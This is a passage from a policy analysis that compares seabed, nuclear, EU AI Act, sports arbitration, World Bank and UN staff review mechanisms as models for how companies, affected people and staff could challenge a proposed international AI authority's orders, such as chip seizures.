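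The judges relied heavily on the Council's own instructions. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes how the Council insisted on due process, transparency and fairness, and on giving contractors a chance to respond. The Chamber also drew on older documents in which the Seabed Authority discussed how to treat contractors fairly. A new AI authority would have no such documents, and the MIRI draft treaty contains no comparable promise to companies.

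#### What the case did to the inquiry

An early attempt to protect NORI almost harmed it. On 29 June the president of the Chamber asked both sides to avoid anything that might hinder a later order. The Seabed Authority's lawyers thought this request also covered the renewal of NORI's contract, and the technical commission stopped work on the renewal three weeks before the contract expired. The commission resumed after NORI made clear that it wanted a decision, and the Council extended the contract for five years within days of the Chamber's order. A laboratory waiting for permission to start a training run could have the same problem if a judge halted all action by both sides, including work on the approval it needs.

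After the order, the Council asked the technical commission to give the contractors the missing information by the end of the second part of the 2027 session, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The second part has fallen in July in each of the past three years, so NORI may wait until mid-2027 for explanations it requested in April 2026. The Chamber declined to suspend the inquiry, but it expected the Seabed Authority to provide these explanations before taking additional steps, so the order may still delay the inquiry by a year.

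The group's American application is moving faster. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by mid-December 2026. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace has suggested the lawsuit is a "distraction tactic". Antsygina replies that a purely tactical case would be unlikely to win a unanimous ruling on contractors' rights, but she accepts that the case also takes up the regulator's time while the American application proceeds.

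An AI authority should expect both motives in the same case. A cloud group could have one subsidiary contest an inquiry while another builds a cluster in a country outside the treaty. In the seabed case, Judge Kittichaisaree wrote in a separate declaration that the Chamber may examine at the next stage whether NORI's conduct amounts to evading the treaty by hiding behind separate companies.

### A nuclear fuel factory under administration

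Unlike NORI, which went to court before the Seabed Authority had punished it, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company that made reactor fuel in Lingen, Germany, went to court after the European Commission had imposed a sanction. Article 83 of the Euratom treaty lets the Commission punish a company directly for breaking the nuclear safeguards rules, in addition to its inspection powers under Article 81. The mildest sanction is a warning. The Commission can also withdraw benefits such as financial assistance, place the company under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material.

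A company sanctioned by the European Commission under the Euratom Treaty can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The appeal automatically suspends the sanction, but the Commission or a member state can ask the Court to order immediate enforcement. Article 144 of the treaty gives the Court unlimited jurisdiction over these sanctions, so it can change a sanction as well as annul it. Article 189 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea denies this kind of power to judges reviewing decisions of the seabed authority.

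In May 1990 Advanced Nuclear Fuels shipped nuclear material to its American parent company in Richland, Washington, without notifying the European Commission in advance. The Commission found that the company had also broken the rules on recording how much material it held and what the material contained. The preamble to *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) records that the company had an opportunity to give its side before the Commission acted. The Commission then put the company under administration from 21 August to 21 December 1990. The administrators were to control only matters connected with safeguards, leaving the rest of the business to its owners.

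The company appealed, and the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The European Court of Justice issued its order on that request, *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, on 7 December 1990, when only two weeks of the planned administration remained. The Court dismissed the company's case on 21 January 1993, nearly two and a half years after the Commission imposed the sanction.

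Because the sanction lasts four months and a judgment takes years, whether the sanction is enforced immediately matters more than the final ruling. If the suspension holds, the company can fix its records in the meantime, and the administrators may have nothing left to do by the time the Court rules against it. If the Court lifts the suspension, the administrators' term will end before the company can win. An AI treaty that copied Article 83 would therefore need a judge who could decide on enforcement within days.

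### AI developers and the European Commission

The Commission now has similar powers over AI developers. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to meet duties on documentation and copyright, and on safety for the most capable models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

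Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 allows it to require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. None of these articles allows the Commission to take chips.

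Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. Developers can also dispute how the Commission classifies their models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that call for the strictest duties, but a developer may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

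A developer can go to the EU's General Court to challenge a binding decision addressed to it, and has two months to do so. It need not be a European company. As with competition inspections, the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over a fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. They have narrower powers over an order to withdraw a model, which they can annul but not replace with a different order.

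EU judges generally leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it has made a manifest error. Since the 2005 Tetra Laval judgment, about a merger in the packaging industry, they have also checked whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and supports the conclusion. In a case about a model evaluation, they would not repeat the tests, but they would check whether the Commission's testers had used the right version of the model and had reported the tests it passed as well as those it failed.

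The enforcement powers are only four months old, and no court has ruled on them yet. An older case involving the chipmaker Intel suggests how closely EU judges can examine technical evidence, and how long that can take. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for rebates that, in its view, had kept computer makers from buying a rival's processors. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014. In 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back because the lower court had not properly considered Intel's criticism of the economic test behind the decision. The General Court then examined the test, found it flawed and annulled the fine in January 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in October 2024.

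Intel could wait 15 years because a refund would still be worth having. After a wait that long, a developer that had to withdraw a model would win only the right to sell an obsolete product. For such a developer, the early decision on whether to suspend the order would matter most, as it did for Advanced Nuclear Fuels.

### Russia's laboratory data before sports arbitrators

A dispute over doping records shows that a faster procedure can handle contested technical evidence. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private foundation under Swiss law, although governments provide half its funding and govern it jointly with the Olympic movement. National anti-doping agencies sign a code that gives WADA its power over them and sends disputes about compliance to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. This arrangement needed no treaty, and an AI authority created by states could not simply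 copy it. But operators might have to accept arbitration as a condition of receiving chips.

In 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, on condition that WADA received the data of the Moscow laboratory at the centre of an earlier doping scandal. WADA collected the data in January 2019, and its investigators compared it with an older copy of the laboratory's database that a whistleblower had already provided. The investigators and forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne found that someone had deleted or altered evidence of positive tests, in some cases only weeks before the handover. They also found planted messages that seemed to incriminate the laboratory's former director.

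In December 2019 WADA's executive committee decided on four years of sanctions, including a ban on the Russian flag and anthem at the Olympic Games and world championships. RUSADA disputed the decision. Under WADA's rules, the dispute put the sanctions on hold and required WADA to bring the case and prove it.

Three arbitrators heard the case over four days in November 2020 and took evidence from technical experts on both sides. On 17 December they ruled that RUSADA had broken the code, because the data WADA received was neither complete nor authentic. But they cut the sanctions from four years to two, citing proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete cleanly. They added that the shorter period did not excuse what the Russian authorities had done.

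The dispute was manageable because the experts could compare the database with an older copy and point to entries that existed in one version and not in the other. The arbitrators did not have to judge whether the laboratory's records looked suspicious without anything to compare them with. A monitoring authority could prepare for a similar hearing by collecting logs from chip clusters as the machines produce them and storing them where the operator cannot change them. If it had only the logs that an operator handed over after an accusation, arbitrators might be unable to tell a forgery from a software fault.

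Forensic evidence could show that someone had altered the data, but not whether the right sanction was two years or four. The arbitrators decided the length themselves, which the Seabed Disputes Chamber could not have done. WADA's president said he was disappointed with the shorter sanction. Governments would be far more reluctant to let three arbitrators halve a sanction they considered necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

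### An order to surrender chips

Suppose the executive council in the MIRI draft finds Brazil in breach and orders it to surrender the chips in the data centre that its operator says is used for weather forecasting. The table compares what existing arrangements offer a company or, in the doping case, a national agency.

| | Seabed Disputes Chamber | Euratom, Article 83 | EU AI Act | Court of Arbitration for Sport |
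|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Contractors, and applicants refused a contract | The company under sanction | Any company to which the Commission addresses a binding decision | RUSADA could dispute the sanction; WADA then had to bring the case |
| Standard of review | Legality and fair procedure, but not discretion | Full review of the sanction | Full review of fines; narrower review of technical judgements | The arbitrators decide afresh |
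| While the case is pending | Penalties wait, except emergency orders; inquiries continue | The sanction waits unless the Court orders enforcement | The decision applies unless a judge suspends it | The sanction waits |
| Duration | Six weeks for an interim order; final ruling pending | Nearly two and a half years from sanction to judgment | No judgment yet; Intel's case took 15 years | One year from sanction to award |
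| Remedy | Orders to the Seabed Authority; damages | Annulment or a different sanction | Annulment; a fine may also go up or down | Confirmation, cancellation or a lighter sanction |

To use the seabed model, the operator would first need something like a mining contract, so the treaty could treat each approval of a training run as a licence that entitles its holder to sue. The judges could then ask whether the council had told the operator what the inspectors found and let it reply, and whether the treaty allowed the council to take chips for this kind of breach. But if the treaty gave the council discretion to choose between sealing the machines and removing them, the judges could not find that sealing would have been enough. The operator could keep its chips while it sued unless the order counted as an emergency, so the council would have a strong incentive to classify it as one.

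Euratom offers the closest parallel, because Article 83 already allows the Commission to take nuclear material away from a company. Under a similar rule for AI, an operator's appeal would suspend an order to surrender its chips unless the authority persuaded a judge that waiting was too dangerous. The judge could also substitute a milder sanction. Placing a data centre under outside administrators is an attractive alternative, since they could control which programs ran on the chips while work such as weather forecasting continued. The administrators would need to be engineers trusted by both the authority and the operator, and a four-month term might be too short to establish what the cluster had been doing.

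Under the EU's ordinary rules, which cover the AI Act, the authority could take the chips unless the operator showed that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Losing money does not normally count, because a court can award compensation later. A judge might therefore let the authority take the chips even if the operator had a good case, and the operator might get them back years later, when they had lost most of their value. The operator's better argument would be that it could not use the machines to prove what it had been running if the authority wiped or destroyed them. NORI persuaded the seabed judges with a similar argument, that money cannot make up for a lost chance to defend oneself.

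Under the anti-doping model, the authority would have to prove its case before it could take anything. Arbitrators could examine the logs, hear engineers from both sides and reach their own decision, such as ordering the operator to give up half the cluster or accept closer monitoring for two years. The year's wait would be intolerable if the operator could keep training a forbidden model in the meantime. It would be much easier to accept if inspectors had already sealed the machines, though an innocent operator would then lose a year's use of them.

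Under the November 2025 version of the draft, American and Chinese companies would have the least use for any of these procedures, because their governments could veto an order against them. The earlier version has no veto, so an American company could lose its chips even if the US government objected. That would give the United States its own reason to want a court that companies could use.

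## How affected people complain to the World Bank Inspection Panel

A hospital that rents computing time from the Brazilian data centre would struggle to use any procedure designed for regulated companies. If a monitoring authority made the operator switch off its chips, the hospital might lose the program that reads its scans. But the order would bind the operator, and the hospital would have no licence from or contract with the authority.

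The World Bank lends mainly to governments, so a farmer who loses his land to a dam or road the Bank financed has no contract with it, and immunity usually protects it from his lawsuit. In 1993 the Bank's Board of Executive Directors, which represents its member governments, created the three-member Inspection Panel to hear from people in his position. The Panel was the first accountability mechanism, an office that investigates complaints from people harmed by an organization's projects and reports to its board. Other development banks have since set up their own.

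### The Narmada dam and the Bank's own rules

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river. The project would displace more than 100,000 people, and a movement of villagers and activists, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, fought it for years. In 1991 the Bank asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, to lead a review. His team reported in June 1992 that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment. India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993 and later finished the dam without it.

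The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) describes the Panel as a political concession that communities harmed by such projects extracted from the Bank. Members of the US Congress helped them by threatening to withhold American money for the Bank's poorest borrowers.

Like Morse, the Panel compares the conduct of the Bank's staff with the Bank's own policies, a method specialists call compliance review. The Panel first asks whether staff seriously failed to follow those policies when they designed, appraised or supervised a project. If they did, it asks whether that failure caused some or all of the harm.

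Suppose a government uses a Bank loan to build a road through a village, and ten families lose their fields without payment. The Bank's standard on resettlement requires compensation. If the Bank's staff never checked who would lose land, the Panel can find that the Bank failed to comply with its standard and that this contributed to the families' loss. If the staff checked carefully but the government hid the ten families from them, the Panel may find that the Bank complied, even though the families lost just as much. The Panel does not investigate the government or the building contractor, and it cannot annul a loan, stop construction or award damages.

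The Panel can examine the facts closely, with field visits and outside experts, but it can assess them only against the Bank's policies, so it cannot find a failure where the Bank has no policy. This limit matters less at the Bank than it would elsewhere, because the Bank has many policies. Ten environmental and social standards, on matters such as labour, pollution and the rights of indigenous peoples, apply to projects approved since October 2018.

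### Filing a complaint

The current rules are in a Board resolution of March 2025 and the Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025). Two or more people in the project's country can complain if they have common concerns and believe that the project has directly harmed them or is likely to. A local representative can file for them. A foreign organization can file for them only if it contends that no suitable local representative exists and the Board agrees. An Executive Director can also request an investigation of serious alleged violations, and the Board can order one at any time.

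Before people complain to the Panel, someone must have raised the problem with the Bank's management and given it a reasonable chance to respond. Complainants can write in their own language, without a form, and do not need to know which policy the Bank broke. The Panel rejects anonymous complaints but keeps names confidential on request. It also rejects complaints about procurement (the purchase of goods and services for a project) and repeat complaints without new evidence.

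People can complain as soon as management starts considering a project. If the Board approved the project on or after 8 September 2020, they can complain until 15 months after the loan's closing date. For older projects, they can complain only until the loan closes or the Bank has paid out 95% of it. If a resettlement site floods three years after the last payment, its residents therefore can't complain to the Panel about the flooding.

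### From complaint to action plan

The table gives the time allowed for each step. The mediation limit comes from *A Guide to the World Bank Accountability Mechanism* by Accountability Counsel, an organization that advises complainants.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to register the complaint | Panel | 15 business days |
| Respond to the complaint | Bank management | 21 business days after registration |
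| Recommend for or against an investigation | Panel | 21 business days after the response |
| Approve the recommendation | Board | 10 business days, unless a director asks for a discussion |
| Accept or refuse mediation | Complainants and borrower | 30 business days after approval |
| Mediate, if both accept | Dispute Resolution Service | One year, plus up to six months |
| Publish an investigation plan | Panel | Six weeks |
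| Investigate | Panel | Six months, as a target |
| Propose an action plan | Bank management | Six weeks after receiving the findings |
| Decide on the action plan | Board | No fixed deadline |
| Publish the report and the plan | Bank | Two weeks after the Board's meeting |

Without mediation, management's action plan reaches the Board about 13 months after the complaint if every step takes the full time allowed. A failed mediation can add a year and a half.

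In its response, management must either show that it followed the policies or explain who was responsible for any serious failure. The Panel then normally visits the area. It may recommend against an investigation even if the complaint meets the formal criteria, for example because management has offered a convincing remedy. At this stage it must not give any view on whether the Bank broke a policy.

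An investigation needs the Board's approval. If the Panel recommends one, the Board may discuss whether the complaint meets the formal criteria, but not whether it is justified.

Once the Board has approved an investigation, the complainants and the borrowing government can choose mediation by the Dispute Resolution Service, which the Board created in 2020. Because the government takes part, the complainants may obtain money or land that an investigation could not order. If the parties settle every issue, the Panel closes the case without determining whether the Bank was at fault. Any eligible issues that the agreement leaves out go back to the Panel.

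The project continues during an investigation, and management must give the Panel access to its project files and let it interview staff. If the Panel comes across imminent or irreversible harm, it can alert the Board and senior management before the investigation ends, but it depends on them to act.

The complainants may read the full report before the Board discusses it, but only after signing a confidentiality agreement. They get two consecutive working days with a paper copy in the Bank's country office and may not photocopy or photograph it. They are supposed to use what they read when management consults them about its action plan. Any part of the plan that depends on the borrower also needs the borrower's agreement. The Panel can tell the Board that management consulted people badly, but according to Accountability Console, the Panel cannot recommend corrective measures of its own.

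Management then monitors its own plan. The Board can ask the Panel to verify the work, and the Panel decides what to propose by answering eight yes-or-no questions, including whether people need urgent redress and whether complainants risk retaliation. The Panel proposes a site visit if six or more answers are yes, a check of documents if three to five are, and no verification if two or fewer are. The procedures describe verification as a tool for "avoiding reputational risks", which may explain why it is optional.

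### Three complaints and their outcomes

Bradlow reports in *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* that the Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, about projects in 56 countries. Fifty-two of the complaints came from Africa. Only a minority of all complaints led to a full investigation.

The Panel received its first complaint in October 1994. It concerned Arun III, a hydroelectric dam costing about a billion dollars that Nepal wanted to build in a remote valley. Nepali critics said the Bank had not properly examined smaller alternatives or the effects on people in the valley. The Panel investigated and found shortcomings. In August 1995 the Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, withdrew from the project, partly because he doubted that a country as poor as Nepal could manage such a large investment. The Bank could still withdraw easily because it had not yet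 lent the money. Nepal then had years of severe power cuts, which the dam's supporters blame on the critics. An Indian state-owned company began building a larger dam there in 2018.

Villagers in Uganda complained in 2014 and 2015 that construction workers on a Bank-financed road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal were sexually abusing girls, some of whom became pregnant. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015, before the Panel had finished. In August 2016, the Panel reported that the Bank had failed to prepare for the influx of male workers and had supervised the project poorly. The Bank paid for support for the girls, set up a global task force on gender-based violence and tightened its requirements for contractors. Bradlow counts the case among the successes. It probably most helped people near later projects, since no policy change could undo the harm to the girls.

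The REGROW project in Tanzania comes closest to the work of an authority that enforces rules. In 2017 the Bank approved $150 million to develop tourism in the country's southern parks, including Ruaha National Park. Complainants told the Panel in 2023 that park rangers had killed people, seized cattle and tried to drive villagers off land that the government wanted for the park. The Board approved an investigation in November 2023. The Bank suspended payments in April 2024, and the project ended that November at the government's request.

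The Panel found serious failures in how the Bank had planned and supervised the project. The Bank had made violent clashes with villagers more likely by strengthening the park agency's ability to enforce the law. The Panel could examine whether the Bank had considered what armed rangers might do with its support, but it could not decide whether a particular ranger had committed murder. In April 2025 the Board approved an action plan that included help with livelihoods around the park and support for legal advice. The Oakland Institute, an American research group that had helped the complainants, condemned the plan for not compensating the victims.

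### Criticisms of the Panel, and the replies

#### Control by the Board

In the 1990s the Board blocked or narrowed several investigations the Panel had recommended. In 1997, for example, it confined an inquiry into a power project at Singrauli in India to a study of documents in Washington. To stop this, a 1999 reform introduced the limits on what directors may discuss. The limits have largely worked, but they do not restrict what the Board does with a finished report.

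The Board of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, showed in June 2026 how much that matters. In 2022 the IFC's own accountability mechanism, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), began examining complaints about six IFC-backed microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor households in Cambodia. Complainants reported losing land and going hungry, and some families said their children had left school to help repay the debts. The CAO found that the IFC had broken its own environmental and social policies.

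On 24 June the IFC's Board rejected that finding. The CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced her resignation the next day, according to *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026), by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The Board also made the CAO suspend 11 similar cases and barred it from taking new ones.

Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) explains IFC management's legal argument that the policies covered what borrowers did with a loan, while a separate set of principles covered how lenders made and collected it. A board that adopts a policy has some claim to explain what it meant, but it is much harder to defend deciding the question only after an investigation has gone against the organization, and then closing every other case that raises the same issue. The Board did approve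 a special action plan, which the CAO will monitor, for the 18 complainants, so those who complained first may still get something.

The Inspection Panel was not involved, but largely the same directors sit on both boards. Compliance review depends on who makes the final decision about what a policy covers, and at the World Bank Group the Panel does not make that decision.

#### Slow and weak remedies

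The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) lists two complaints that the Panel registered, one about a coastal project in Togo in September 2021 and one about a road in Bolivia in January 2023. In March 2026 management was still carrying out the action plans for both. *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system*, a guest opinion in Devex, describes a "persistent inability to deliver remedy when projects cause harm".

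Part of the explanation is that the Bank rarely controls the land or the police. A government must agree to hand over new fields, and it may see little reason to agree once the Bank has stopped paying. Cancelling a loan can therefore end both the Bank's part in the harm and its influence over whether the harm is repaired. This excuse is weaker where the Bank could pay people itself. It could set money aside at the start of a risky project to repair any harm, so that it depends less on the borrower's goodwill later.

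#### Management's influence

Management responds to the complaint, writes the action plan and checks its own progress. It can also avoid an investigation by promising early to fix the problems, because the Panel must consider such promises when it decides what to recommend. This may be the quickest way for a complainant to get help, but it relies on management to keep its promise without the pressure of an investigation.

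The rules protect the Panel's members from pressure. Members serve a single five-year term and may never work for the World Bank Group afterwards. Former staff must wait two years before joining the Panel. If the three members disagree, they must state both the majority and the minority view, so management gains little by persuading one of them.

Management draws up the action plan because it has the money and deals with the borrower every day. But the CAO recommends remedies to the IFC, so an investigator can evidently do this without running projects. The Panel's lack of this power looks more like a concession to management than a practical necessity.

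#### Retaliation

In 2014 the pastor Omot Agwa interpreted for the Panel during an investigation in Ethiopia. The authorities arrested him in March 2015 and later charged him under the country's anti-terrorism law. The Panel has had guidelines on retaliation since 2018. It can hide complainants' names and meet them away from government buildings, but it cannot stop the police from arresting them. Confidentiality also works badly in a small village, where people can guess who complained because they know whose house the project destroyed.

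Accountability Console recommends letting the Panel start investigations without a complaint, so that nobody has to put their name to one. The CAO did this in 2020 over allegations of child sexual abuse at IFC-backed schools in Kenya. At the Bank, an Executive Director can already request an investigation, but directors represent governments and may not want to upset the borrower.

### Merging three complaint bodies into one

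On 8 June 2026, the World Bank Group's boards approved merging the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into a single body for the whole group. India's Executive Director had promised civil society groups "No dilution, no regression" in October 2025, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank pledges 'no regression' as it weighs accountability overhaul* (2025). A two-person task force consulted the public and published its draft report in March 2026.

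The World Bank (2026) argues that a single mechanism will be simpler for complainants. The public and private arms increasingly finance the same projects, and the people affected can hardly know which arm paid for what. In a case about the Nachtigal hydroelectric project in Cameroon, mediators from the Dispute Resolution Service, the CAO and the African Development Bank had to work together. A merger could also extend the better of the two mechanisms' rules to all complainants. For example, the Panel could gain the CAO's powers to start its own cases and recommend remedies.

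Nothing guarantees that outcome. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, a group that supports complainants, read the draft report as showing that the existing bodies generally work well. "Integration isn't strictly needed," she said in Accountability Counsel's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*. The Bretton Woods Project objects that the boards voted before the Bank published the task force's final report, and approved a structure before anyone had written its rules. Because the three bodies have different protections, the promise to keep existing ones is modest, and the boards could meet it by leaving the Panel's weaker powers unchanged.

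Bradlow and his co-author David Hunter, who both took part in setting up the Panel, had proposed a three-member panel to review compliance across the group and a separate office to mediate. They argued that three people can withstand pressure from management better than one person can. The boards instead chose a single head, at vice-president level, to run compliance, mediation and advice.

The World Bank's *Director General, WBG Independent Accountability Mechanism* (2026), the job notice for that post, includes some of the Panel's protections. The Director General will serve one five-year term, may not work for the group afterwards, and can be removed only if the boards find cause. These rules protect against retaliation by management, but they would not have helped Ferretti, whose findings the Board itself rejected. The notice also states that compliance work is "not a judicial, quasi-judicial,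 or legal enforcement mechanism".

Applications closed on 3 September. Sixty civil society groups had asked for a formal role in the selection, according to Accountability Counsel's *60 Civil Society Organizations Call on the World Bank Group* (2026). Heinrich Böll Foundation reported that the World Bank Group was still developing the new body's policy in October. Until the new body takes over, the three existing bodies continue under their present rules, so people harmed by a Bank project still write to the Panel.

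The Bank is also narrowing access in some joint projects with other lenders. Amoako and Megan Pearson point out in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that the Bank and these lenders have agreed to apply only one institution's standards to such projects. People harmed by one can complain only to that institution, even though both lent the money.

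### Who could complain about an AI authority

Under the Panel's rules on standing, two nurses or two patients at the Brazilian hospital could complain about the loss of its scanning program if it harmed them directly. A hospital in Portugal that used the same data centre could not, because its patients are not in the country where the harmful decision took effect. That restriction makes sense for a dam, which mainly affects people nearby, but cloud computing has customers in many countries. An AI authority would therefore have to let people complain if they depended on the machines, wherever they lived.

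Neighbours of a raided site would fit the Panel's existing rules best. If inspectors or the police accompanying them blocked an ambulance or damaged homes, several people in one place would have suffered a harm they could describe without technical knowledge. Researchers who lost their jobs because of a ban would qualify if at least two complained together. A panel for an AI authority should also accept complaints from one person, because a researcher who was the only one her government monitored would not qualify under the existing rules.

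The Panel also hears complaints that the Bank failed to supervise a borrower. People living near a laboratory might likewise complain that the authority had ignored warnings about a dangerous experiment. But if the feared harm were a catastrophe from superintelligence, everyone on Earth could claim to be affected, so the treaty would need a narrower test, such as a specific written warning that the authority had not answered.

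All of these people would then lack policies to rely on. The MIRI draft treaty hardly mentions the people nearby. The earlier version's duty to take "absolute care" with sensitive information might help a researcher whose private messages leaked, but the nurses would find no rule about hospitals.

The authority would therefore have to write its own safeguards before a panel could do anything useful. The Bank's standards suggest some of them:

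| Affected people | Closest World Bank standard | A matching policy for an AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and patients who lose computing access | Assessment of risks and impacts | Find out who relies on the chips and arrange a replacement before switching them off, except in an emergency |
| Researchers whose field becomes prohibited | Resettlement and loss of livelihoods | Pay for retraining or lost income for a fixed period |
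| Researchers under monitoring | None that fits well | Limit what the authority collects, how long it keeps the records and who may read them |
| Neighbours of a raided site | Community health and safety | Keep emergency routes open and repair any damage |

Lawyers would argue over words such as "emergency", and the Cambodian case suggests that the authority's council would want to settle that argument itself.

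### When the organization coerces instead of lending

Compliance review is better suited to the unintended harms of enforcement than to the intended ones. The Bank treats farmers' loss of land as a side effect, and its policies require the borrower to avoid it or make up for it. Much of the harm from an AI authority would be intentional. A ban on a line of research is supposed to stop researchers from doing that work, so a compliance panel could not call their loss a failure. It could check whether the authority had followed its own procedure and paid the promised support. The hospital's case is more promising because the authority has no interest in switching off the scanning program.

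A coercive AI authority would have an advantage over the Bank, because it could correct its own orders without a borrower's consent. In Tanzania the Bank could stop its payments, but it could not command the rangers. If an AI authority had ordered the chips switched off, it could let the operator switch some of them back on to run the hospital's program. But it would not be a bank and might have no money to pay for other remedies, so its members would have to provide a compensation fund in advance.

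Governments would still carry out much of the enforcement, and a panel confined to the authority's conduct could not judge the police who conducted a raid. But it could follow the reasoning in the Tanzanian case and examine whether the authority had known of the force's record of violence, set conditions for the raid and responded to early reports of abuse.

The reporting line creates a more serious difficulty. The Inspection Panel investigates management and reports to the Board, which oversees management. Under the MIRI draft, a panel that reported to the executive council could examine the Coalition Technical Body's conduct, but it would have to ask the council to condemn its own inspection orders and findings of breach. If the panel also needed the council's consent to open an investigation, the United States or China could veto it. The panel would therefore need the right to open cases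 and publish its findings without the council's permission.

Publishing reports would be harder than at the Bank, where they eventually go online. A report on a raid might reveal how intelligence services had found the site or how to hide the next one. The panel could see the secret evidence and publish a shorter version, but complainants would have to trust its account of what it had left out. They might also face worse retaliation than the Bank's critics do. A government eager to show loyalty to the treaty could accuse them of helping a forbidden project. A government that resented the treaty might organize complaints itself, so the panel would have to find out whether the nurses were speaking for themselves.

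The hospital could go thirteen months without its scans, because the Panel's rules would not keep the chips running while the complaint was pending. The Panel's practice of raising an alarm during an investigation would help the nurses more than its final report. An AI authority could strengthen this practice by requiring the technical body to respond to an alarm within a day, either by restoring the hospital's service or by explaining in writing why that would be dangerous.

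## How staff appeal to the ILO and UN administrative tribunals

An inspector sacked by the monitoring authority could expect a binding judgment, whereas the nurses could hope for a critical report at best. Most international organizations let staff take employment disputes to an administrative tribunal, a standing court within the international system.

These tribunals exist because immunity also prevents staff from suing their employer in national courts. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, created the first such tribunal in 1927. The ILO took it over in 1946 and opened it to other organizations in 1949 because their officials "did not have legal protection at the national level" (ILO, 2015).

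### Why the UN must obey its own tribunal

The UN set up a separate tribunal in 1949. The Secretary-General later dismissed American employees who had refused to answer questions from US Senate investigators about communist activity. In 1953 the tribunal ruled for eleven of them and awarded compensation. The United States did not want the UN to pay, and the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the Assembly could refuse to pay.

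In *Effect of Awards* (1954), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to three that the UN General Assembly could not refuse to pay compensation that the UN Administrative Tribunal had awarded to staff. The UN Charter does not mention a staff tribunal, but the judges held that the Assembly could create one because the UN needed it to work efficiently. They also said that leaving staff without a remedy would hardly be consistent with the UN's aim of promoting justice. Some governments objected that a body created by the Assembly could not bind the Assembly. The judges replied that the Assembly had created a court whose judgments bound the UN, not an advisory committee. The Assembly could change the tribunal's statute for the future, but it could not set aside an award.

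An AI authority could rely on this opinion to create a staff tribunal even if its treaty did not mention one. Relying on it to create a tribunal for data centre operators would be riskier. Operators, like staff, would face an organization immune from lawsuits. But the UN cannot function without staff who trust it, whereas the authority's executive council could argue that lawsuits from operators would only obstruct its work. The treaty should therefore create any tribunal for outsiders.

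### A case in the UN system

Since July 2009 the UN has had two levels of court, the Dispute Tribunal and the Appeals Tribunal. The General Assembly appoints their judges to seven-year terms.

If the UN decides not to renew the contract of a procurement officer in Nairobi, she has 60 days to request a management evaluation, in which a separate office checks whether the decision followed the rules. The office should answer within 45 days, or 30 for staff in New York. She then has 90 days to file with the Dispute Tribunal. Whichever side loses has 60 days to appeal. Staff contesting a disciplinary penalty can skip the management evaluation.

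The decision normally stands in the meantime, but a judge can suspend it during the management evaluation if it looks unlawful, the matter is urgent and the harm would be irreparable. The tribunal's rules give the judge five working days to consider such a request, which is still too slow for a challenge inspection.

If the officer wins, the judge can cancel the decision or order the UN to do what it owed her. Compensation normally may not exceed two years' net base salary. In cases about appointment, promotion or dismissal, the judge must also set an amount that the UN may pay instead of complying, so an officer who wins may still lose her job. In a letter drafted in 2025, the General Assembly's legal committee asked for more information on how the UN uses reinstatement and compensation (United Nations (2025)). An AI authority with the same choice could keep an innocent operator's chips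 and pay compensation instead of returning them.

Most disputes do not reach a judge. The United Nations (2024) reported that the evaluation office for the UN Secretariat received 401 requests in 2023. The office upheld 277 decisions and reversed only 11, while 97 requests ended in some other way. By the end of the year, 82% of the requests had not gone on to the Dispute Tribunal (United Nations, 2024). Some of the employees who made these requests were presumably satisfied, but others may have given up or still had time to file.

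| 2023 | Dispute Tribunal | Appeals Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 198 | 116 |
| Cases closed | 204 | 110 |
| Judgments | 145 | 97 |
| Pending at the end of the year | 116 | 105 |

The Dispute Tribunal dismissed 138 of the 204 cases it closed. The other 66 probably include some that staff withdrew, so fewer than a third of applicants won. Dividing the pending cases by the number closed in the year gives a wait of roughly seven months for a judgment and eleven more for an appeal. If the officer in Nairobi used all the time allowed at each step, her case would last a little over two years.

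New cases had fallen by more than half since 2015, but they may rise again. The UN is short of money and has been cutting jobs, and in October 2025 several governments urged the tribunals to prepare for more work (United Nations).

### A single hearing at the ILO tribunal

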